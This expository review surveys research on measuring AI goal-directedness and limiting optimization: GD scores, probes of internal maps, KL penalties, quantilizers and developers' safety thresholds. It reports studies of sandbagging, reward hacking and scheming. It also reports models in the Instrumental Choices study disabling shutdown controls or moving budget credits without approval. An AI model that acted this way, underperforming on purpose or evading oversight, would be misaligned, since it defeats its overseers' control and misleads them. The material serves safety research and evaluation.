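The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order also mostly held in a test of whether a model would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell, although the Gemini models were out of place. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model and depends only partly on the task. However, all the evidence comes from tasks with blocks, and they say firmly establishing the property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

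Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its abilities on this task, although its average goal-directedness score was among the highest.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could track goal-directedness during training, either to make agents more autonomous or to monitor the risks that such agents bring. Tracking it could also help developers design less agentic models. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an easy metric might increase the danger by helping developers train for more goal-directedness, but they judge a clear picture of the risk to be worth it. They don't propose a score at which a developer should act.

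### A measure near its ceiling

In *GDM paper*, a short commentary on the study, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa lists three possible uses for GD. It might help forecast when models become capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. It might help identify evaluations that fail to bring out a model's full ability. An unexpectedly low score might also indicate sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

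Kwa considers the first use impossible for now because the test is mostly saturated. Even GPT-4 scored above 70%, and Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95%, so a model far more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 could score only slightly higher. Kwa also suspects that scheming needs a different kind of goal-directedness, closer to instrumental reasoning.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the same figures the opposite way. They emphasize that most models fell short of full goal-directedness on tasks they describe as fairly modest, with at most five blocks. Both interpretations fit the figures. The shortfall matters to someone who wants to know whether the models of early 2025 always did their best, but a developer deciding whether its next model is more dangerous needs harder tasks that leave more room for scores to rise. Even on those tasks, a GD of 1 would show only that a model did what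 the evaluator asked as well as it could, which is what most customers want.

Kwa also objects that the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into steps, with an overall result that evaluators can calculate from the parts. Few real jobs are like this. For example, an engineer diagnosing a software failure chooses each step based on what the last one revealed, so there is no fixed list of steps to test separately.

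GD is more promising for detecting sandbagging, but only if the model holds back on the whole task and not on the individual steps. If the model in the earlier example held back on both, so that its average fell from 15 to 13.5 and its apparent best from 16 to 14, its GD would be 1.5/2. That is still 0.75, so GD would not reveal the sandbagging.

### Maps and plans in a grid world

GD infers a model's abilities from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also examines the model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small, openly released OpenAI model, had to reach a goal square in a grid, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size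 and obstacle density, ran the model ten times on each grid and compared its moves with the shortest route.

The model chose the optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. It did so 100% of the time in open grids and 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

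When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Given two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers conjecture that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. An evaluator who scored the model only against its instructed goal would have counted these detours as random error.

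The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it works), to recover the model's internal map of the grid. The better type of probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, so the model's wrong moves may often have been sensible given where its internal map placed the goal.

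Some of those matches will have occurred by chance, because in an open area two of the four possible moves are often optimal. Across all moves, the recovered map explained the model's behavior slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%). The researchers attribute this to forcing a blurred position onto a single square. The match improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but having more candidates also makes a match easier.

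Another decoder predicted the model's upcoming moves from its activations. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations recorded before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But altering the activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers intervened in every layer at once. The researchers haven't yet established that the model uses the map and plans that the probes decode.

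### Shortcuts in simulated office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether language models behave as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. It cites the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues as part of the theoretical basis for treating that question as well-defined. The paper counts how often models take shortcuts such as disabling a shutdown control or acquiring resources without approval, but doesn't calculate POWER, the formal measure in those theorems, for any model. The formal measure therefore influenced the test's design, although the researchers are academics and not a developer's evaluation team.

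Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of credit for cloud computing. The model can scale services down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Software checks the state of the simulated computer afterward, so the score doesn't depend on interpreting the model's reasoning. Each task has eight versions, which vary conditions such as monitoring, stakes and permission. Ten models ran each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

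Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they account for two thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The conditions mattered as much as the model:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
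| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The fall from 17 to 1 is the best evidence that the models took shortcuts because the shortcuts were useful, since permission was the same in both versions. These 18 runs broke no rule, so the rate of actual violations differs a little from the headline figure. Blocking the official route had the largest effect. When it was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

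A review done largely by other models found that 83 of the 86 cases were real shortcuts aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first. On the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder about policy, an explicit rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18.

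Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. The behavior looks more like excessive persistence at an assigned job, which is a problem for using GD as a safety score. If the return counts only whether the budget was fixed, GLM-5.1 was more goal-directed than GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5's restraint looks like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, such as the principle that it's good to make money, but not by fraud.

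### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Arguments about power-seeking assume that a dangerous system would pursue the same wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how consistent models' failures are. The project came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic. It splits a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance, the part that changes:

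error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance ÷ error

For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 90, and another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, so its error incoherence is 0. The second model's answers average 100, so its error is all variance and its error incoherence is 1.

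Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Even within a single question, attempts with longer than usual reasoning were less consistent, although about equally accurate.

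Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent or less consistent, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

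Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, argues that the score can't support this conclusion. Because the score is a ratio, a superhuman system that almost never erred would count as highly incoherent if its few errors varied, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Bias can also come from inability, as with the small networks, in which case it isn't evidence about a model's aims.

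One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", but its abstract still suggests that AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

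A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, points out that a long argument can probably make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Any model's answers would then vary more with longer reasoning, and the finding about length would describe the questions more than the models.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rigorously measure hidden or open-ended goals, because bias is defined only relative to a known right answer. This is the method's main limitation for safety decisions. A model that concealed a goal by answering every question correctly would show no error to analyze.

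### Persistence, drift and stated preferences

Other experiments from 2026 measure narrower properties. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation, then pressured them to do something else. Recent models held to the goal well, but when given a record of weaker agents drifting away from it, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. Drift may also have a safety benefit, since the researchers note that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long periods currently limits the risk of deception.

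*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent keeps working until an outside checker confirms that it has produced the requested number of items. On one type of task, agents completed no instances under standard control software, but 25% to 50% under software that tracked the remaining work. This complicates the idea that goal-directedness belongs to the model, since changing the software around a model can make it far more persistent.

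A looser approach is to read what models write. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) analyzes 946 plans by models playing the board game Risk. Gemini referred explicitly to the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with such references and 4.1 on other turns. However, a player can pursue victory without mentioning it. Gemini also mentioned it most when it was already close to winning, so the larger gain may partly reflect a stronger position.

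Evaluators can't safely calculate MEG from a utility function based on a model's answers about what it prefers. Earlier research found that models' choices between pairs of statements fit a utility function, and that the fit was better in larger models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the details of the statements and found that preferences were less coherent than the earlier research had suggested, and that reasoning affected coherence more than size did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and behavior across a range of recent models, though not the most advanced.

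*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that military testers lack a general criterion for goal drift and that the measures researchers have proposed are early and not standardized. It remains an open problem to tell whether a system that changes its priorities is adapting properly to new intelligence or has drifted because it misread its orders.

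### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard object to objective measurement of goal-directedness in general, as well as to MEG. They start from Dennett's test, under which attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps predict the system's behavior. Several attributions may predict equally well in different contexts. If usefulness is their only justification, nothing else makes one of them the system's real goal.

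One response is to look for the goal inside the system, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse looking for something yellow may be heading for cheese without representing cheese. To test whether a network's goal can be read from its weights, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the weights to a classifier. It did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned.

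This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. It used the raw weights of very simple networks, whereas the grid-world study read a model's activations while it was working and recovered the approximate location of the goal. The model's prompt already included that location, so the probe showed that the model had encoded the goal it was given. Detecting such a goal is much easier than finding one that nobody supplied.

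The GD results also count partly against the argument. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that comparing a model with its own abilities could in theory solve some of their problem cases, such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move. The rankings were also similar across tasks, as we would expect if GD measured something real. But the score depends on the evaluator's choices. In three of the four tasks, Everitt and colleagues had to hint that a first arrangement might not be the best, because some models didn't reliably realize it. Without the hint, those models might have looked less goal-directed.

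*The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper about human override of AI agents, accepts that a measure of goal-directedness (GD) is relative to a set of candidate goals, but argues that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. The speed of a passenger walking through a train also depends on whether it is measured relative to the carriage or the ground, but observers who agree on the reference point get the same number. Likewise, two evaluators who agree on the task, the steps and the prompt should get about the same GD.

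Under this argument, a developer could still use such a score in a decision, but would have to justify the chosen goal and setting and show that the score predicts behavior in other settings. None of these experiments compared its scores with the same models' behavior after release. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching agents in realistic simulations, but this has the same problem because the simulation may not resemble real use. *Instrumental Choices* comes close to that proposal because it records actions without attributing a goal, and it warns against treating its rates as estimates of risk in deployment.

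### Citations in developers' safety documents

No developer's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks at release, appears to cite any of these experiments, and neither does any published risk report. This includes Google DeepMind, where much of the goal-directedness work took place. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at MIT, the company instead used an internal set of tests for deceptive alignment to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro against its two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, and concluded that the model had reached neither.

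In tests of Gemini models, goal-directedness is a condition that evaluators create. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes adding prompts that encourage goal-directedness or give the model a hidden goal, then checking whether the model schemes. No Gemini model schemed without such prompts.

Recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations did change one developer's risk assessment. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those disclosures.

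## Training practice: limiting how far a model is optimized

When developers train a language model to earn a reward, they have often penalized its KL divergence from the model they started with. Researchers also use this divergence to measure how much optimization the training has applied. If developers adopted the penalty for safety, then a formal measure of optimization has informed safety decisions about many released models, even if developers' safety documents don't include goal-directedness scores.

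### The penalized objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons, so it sometimes gives bad answers high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the KL penalty as a guard against the language model learning to exploit these errors.

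With the penalty, training aims to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is the price of moving away from it. To find the divergence, we take the answers that π writes and average this quantity:

ln [probability of the answer under π ÷ its probability under π₀]

An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or 2.3 nats, each time π gives it.

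*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution. The ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a short answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, the ideal model gives the detailed answer 45% of the time and has a divergence of 0.41 nats from the starting model. Lowering β to 0.2 raises these figures to 94% and 1.96 nats.

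Developers can also choose the divergence directly. In early work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target value. This is the closest training practice has come to a numerical limit on optimization.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also optimize answers without retraining the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest reward.

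To calculate the divergence, give each possible answer a percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. Keeping the best of n multiplies the likelihood of an answer at percentile u by n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step works because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. For n = 64, the divergence is about 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits.

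Yudkowsky's measure scores a result by how rarely the default does at least as well, and it gives a higher figure for the same selection. A single answer has probability 1 − u of matching or beating one at percentile u, so an answer at that percentile scores −ln(1 − u). The best of n answers scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n on average, which for 64 answers is 4.74 nats, or about 6.8 bits.

The two figures differ because luck can raise the score on Yudkowsky's measure. Choosing the best of 64 answers never makes an answer more than 64 times as likely as before, so the divergence can't exceed 6 bits. But the chosen answer will sometimes happen to be in the top thousandth, which scores about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Even a single random answer scores 1.4 bits on average, while its divergence is zero.

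A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sketches how Yudkowsky's average score relates to KL divergence. The score acts as a cross-entropy, and subtracting the entropy, or spread, of the selected results gives the KL divergence. For the best of 64, that entropy is 2.26 bits, the difference between the unrounded average score of 6.84 bits and the KL divergence of 4.58 bits.

The divergence doesn't depend on how outcomes are ranked. If the software kept the worst of the 64 answers, the divergence would still be 4.6 bits, but Yudkowsky's average score would fall to 0.02.

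Beirami and colleagues proved that the standard formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a question has two equally likely answers and one is right, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, however many answers the model writes. The formula gives 4.6 bits for 64 answers, and its value keeps growing as the model writes more. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is so improbable that repeats are rare, as with long essays.

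### Rewards that rise and then fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known study of how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before the results get worse. The researchers worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, optimized language models against those smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

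The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting model's level at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a divergence of about 6 nats, and tested its predictions with up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

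The paper attributes most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in every comparison in that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller b and withstood more optimization. But making the language model five times larger hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

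*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the original study's reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the original study varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

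Gao and colleagues wanted to predict how far developers can safely optimize against a learned reward, and a developer could use such a prediction to decide when to stop training. But two of their findings weaken the case for the KL penalty as a safety limit. First, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, so they advise against using divergence to compare optimization between methods. Second, the penalty worked much like stopping early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. They caution that this second result may depend heavily on the training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

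### When a small divergence is not enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on divergence can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose a reward model overrates one in a million of the starting language model's answers by at least 1,000 points, and one in a trillion by at least a million points. If the language model learns to give the first kind of answer 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 10 points, while its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08 nats. Giving the second kind once in 100,000 answers would raise the reward as much, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Training the model to exploit ever larger errors can therefore raise its reward without limit while the divergence shrinks toward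 zero, though its answers would be no more useful on average than the starting model's.

The opposite result holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality. If quality has no upper bound, the ideal model's true quality can then rise without limit as developers weaken the penalty. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

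Kwa and colleagues also checked which case applied to two open reward models, and found scores consistent with light tails. A search for text that would fool one of the models found nothing worth exploiting. Using the search's best result for 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. So the theorem describes a possible future failure, and these tests give no sign that it affected the models of the time. As a simple protection, they suggest using a reward with a fixed maximum.

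### Reasoning models with and without the penalty

In 2025 many developers turned to training reasoning models on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used a training method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. GRPO kept the KL penalty but added it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, whereas RLHF normally subtracts it from the reward (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

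Two months later *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty. It argued that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving far from the starting model, but that a model learning to reason at length can diverge a great deal, so the restriction is unnecessary. *DAPO* also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, to avoid reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. The full recipe raised the score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50 points. The published breakdown attributes that gain to other changes and does not list the removal of the penalty.

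Other teams gave more practical reasons for dropping the penalty. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports that models trained with GRPO diverge substantially from the starting model even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the starting model uses more computing power than is justified. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the penalty because two copies of the model didn't fit in the memory of the team's two processors. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to produce very long answers, followed *DAPO* in leaving it out.

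*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the KL penalty but corrected its estimate, because the older estimate could make training unstable. The team varied the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, could improve performance in mathematics. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes models for research tasks that were trained with an extra KL penalty on unlikely words in failed attempts. This is meant to keep training stable and prevent the model's output from losing variety too early.

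*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence differently. DeepSeek still trained specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those of earlier models. But instead of a final round of mixed reinforcement learning, it trained one model to match the specialists on text that the model itself had written. In this stage, the divergence measures how far the model still is from the specialists, so the goal of training is to reduce it.

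*DAPO* drops the penalty but still uses clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a word's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one step. But small changes add up over a long training run, and clipping doesn't limit their total.

These recipes come mainly from developers that publish their models or methods. *DAPO* states that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key training details of their reasoning models. Little is known about whether or how developers of the most capable closed models use a KL penalty.

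### Safety limit or quality control

The argument for treating the penalty as a safety measure is that it is meant to limit reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues describe its main purpose in RLHF as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward. A model that exploits those errors is pursuing something its developers didn't intend, which is a small version of the failure that safety researchers worry about.

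Researchers are still studying the penalty as a defense against reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed penalty, one that gradually weakens, and one that periodically replaces the reference copy with the current model. Replacing the copy worked best, but each replacement lets the model move further from where it started, so this method limits each stage of optimization without limiting the total.

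The argument that these limits are quality control rests on the published explanations, most of which concern how well the model works. Beirami and colleagues value a small divergence because it suggests that the model has kept its existing abilities. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with no penalty can make a model forget what it knew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) combines the two concerns, explaining that the penalty keeps a model close both to the answers the reward model learned from and to text of reasonable quality. *DeepSeek-V3.2* excludes failed answers from training when a measure of divergence between recent versions of the model exceeds a threshold, but the stated purpose is stability.

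The decisions to drop the penalty are the most informative evidence, because a team that relied on it to keep a model from becoming dangerous would need another safety argument before removing it. *Magistral* and *Aryabhata 2* cite the computation it requires, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites better performance in mathematics. *DAPO* comes closest to offering another safety argument, because it uses a fixed rule to assign rewards, and a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The reward also has a fixed maximum, which rules out the unbounded rewards described in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. But the rule checks only whether the final answer is correct, and *DAPO* doesn't discuss what a more strongly optimized model might do.

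The recent choices therefore look like engineering decisions. The penalty in RLHF comes closer to a safety decision informed by a formal measure, because it limited divergence partly to stop models from exploiting their rewards. But the harm developers usually had in mind was a bad answer that scored well, and none of these publications describes a developer limiting divergence for fear of a dangerous model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* traces the penalty to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019, so its origins also lie outside the theory of agency.

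### Quantilizers and impact measures

Safety researchers have proposed stricter limits on optimization. One is the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take, and chooses at random from the best fraction q. If q is 1%, it draws from the top 1% of the base distribution instead of always taking the best action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula that also covers actions tied at the cutoff.

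The advantage is a limit on how much more likely any single action can become. With q at 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as great. A KL penalty does not guarantee this, because it averages over all answers. In the heavy-tailed example, a divergence of 0.08 nats was enough to make a class of rare answers 10,000 times as likely.

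*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even though nobody has checked each apple. Quantilization therefore needs a trusted base distribution in which most actions are safe, and the paper raises the question of where one would come from. The guarantee is also weak for very severe harms. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q at 1% could cause one in 100.

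Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since choosing the best of 64 answers makes no answer more than 64 times as likely as before. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta trained its language model Llama 2 on answers selected this way. But they attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity and good results. A model trained to imitate selected answers also doesn't necessarily keep the guarantee.

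Impact measures penalize an agent for its side effects. Attainable utility preservation, one of the best-known versions, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × average of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Q is the total reward the agent could expect for one of the extra goals after that choice, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an office agent can finish a report either with the files it already has or by first obtaining an administrator's password. The password would help with many other goals, so the second route carries a large penalty. A KL penalty might be nearly the same for both routes, because the command that obtains the password could be one short and fairly ordinary line of text.

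To use this method on a language model, a developer would have to choose the extra goals and estimate Q for each one in an open-ended environment. The penalty also makes an agent less useful, so commercial pressure would push developers to set λ low. Turner, who developed the method, was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI and valued the research more for clarifying what power and impact mean.

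No developer appears to have reported using a quantilizer or an impact measure in a deployed model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considered quantilizers and agents that accept the first action above a set standard. It expected both to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict planning everywhere, and did not expect their benefits to justify the loss. It also noted that most methods of limiting optimization remained untested in frontier systems.

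The exception it named is a method that limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. For example, an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program has a reason to write easy tests if it earns a reward when the program passes. Developers can remove that incentive by training the two steps separately and rewarding the tests only if an overseer thinks they look useful. In experiments with language model agents, this prevented reward hacking spread over several steps. The method restricts what training can reward, and developers can apply it without measuring optimization.

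## What safety frameworks and laws say about agency

The leading developers' safety frameworks describe dangerous kinds of agency in words, and staff judge whether a model fits the description. The AI laws enacted in the European Union, California and New York mostly select models by how much computation went into training them. None of these frameworks or laws limits a model by a numerical score for optimization, goal-directedness or power. Their wording still determines what evidence a developer has to collect, and in a few places an agency measure could supply some of that evidence.

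### Anthropic's threshold for sabotage

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* comes close to making goal-directedness a condition. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It applies only if these conditions together make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

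Anthropic does not define "moderate" or name a test for it. Two of the conditions concern how people use a system, so the same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it helps train its successor, but not as a public chatbot. Like POWER, the threshold depends on the system's situation, but it does not require anyone to calculate how much the access increases what the system could achieve.

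The threshold also concerns what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", which is a matter of ability. A model with no tendency to sabotage anything could still cross it. A high GD score wouldn't show that a model had crossed the threshold, because GD compares a model's results with its own abilities.

Once a system crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that the system will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the system can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine restrictions on what models can reach inside the company, tests showing that the models can't commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. An agency measure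 could contribute to the evidence on propensity, although Anthropic doesn't ask for one in the policy.

This recommendation is for the whole industry. For its own part, Anthropic commits to describing its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. It also expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation but doesn't guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the argument as a series of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

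Anthropic does use numbers in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold if it is plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

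Anthropic says even this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised it in April and again in July 2026. The July revision addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. A cutoff for goal-directedness would probably be harder to specify than one for the rate of progress, which companies already track.

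Anthropic has also moved away from fixed tests. Its 2023 policy treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made it a checkpoint that only prompts further evaluation, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level first considered, required those safeguards. The same revision stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required the company to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or set off an alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

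These reasons count less against a formal measure than against a fixed test, because evaluators can calculate GD or MEG on new tasks as old ones become too easy. But a numerical cutoff would require scores to stay comparable when the tasks change, and no one has yet shown that any agency measure's scores do so over a wide range of tasks.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold reaches at most the weakest degree on the scale of influence set out at the start, which is vocabulary. The threshold would work the same way if the company had written "able to complete long tasks unsupervised" instead of "goal-directed", and "goal-directed" is ordinary English anyway.

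### Google's move from instrumental reasoning to stealth

Google's framework drew more on the theory. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, Google added two "instrumental reasoning" thresholds to address deceptive alignment, which it defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control.

A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness here means the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model operates in, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Level 2 when Google can no longer detect or rule out such undermining even by monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

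| Version | Levels | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | Instrumental Reasoning 1 and 2 | Critical levels, in an "initial approach" | Automated monitoring of reasoning at Level 1; research into what to do at Level 2 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | The same two | Exploratory and illustrative | Monitoring "may be applied" at Level 1; research for Level 2 |
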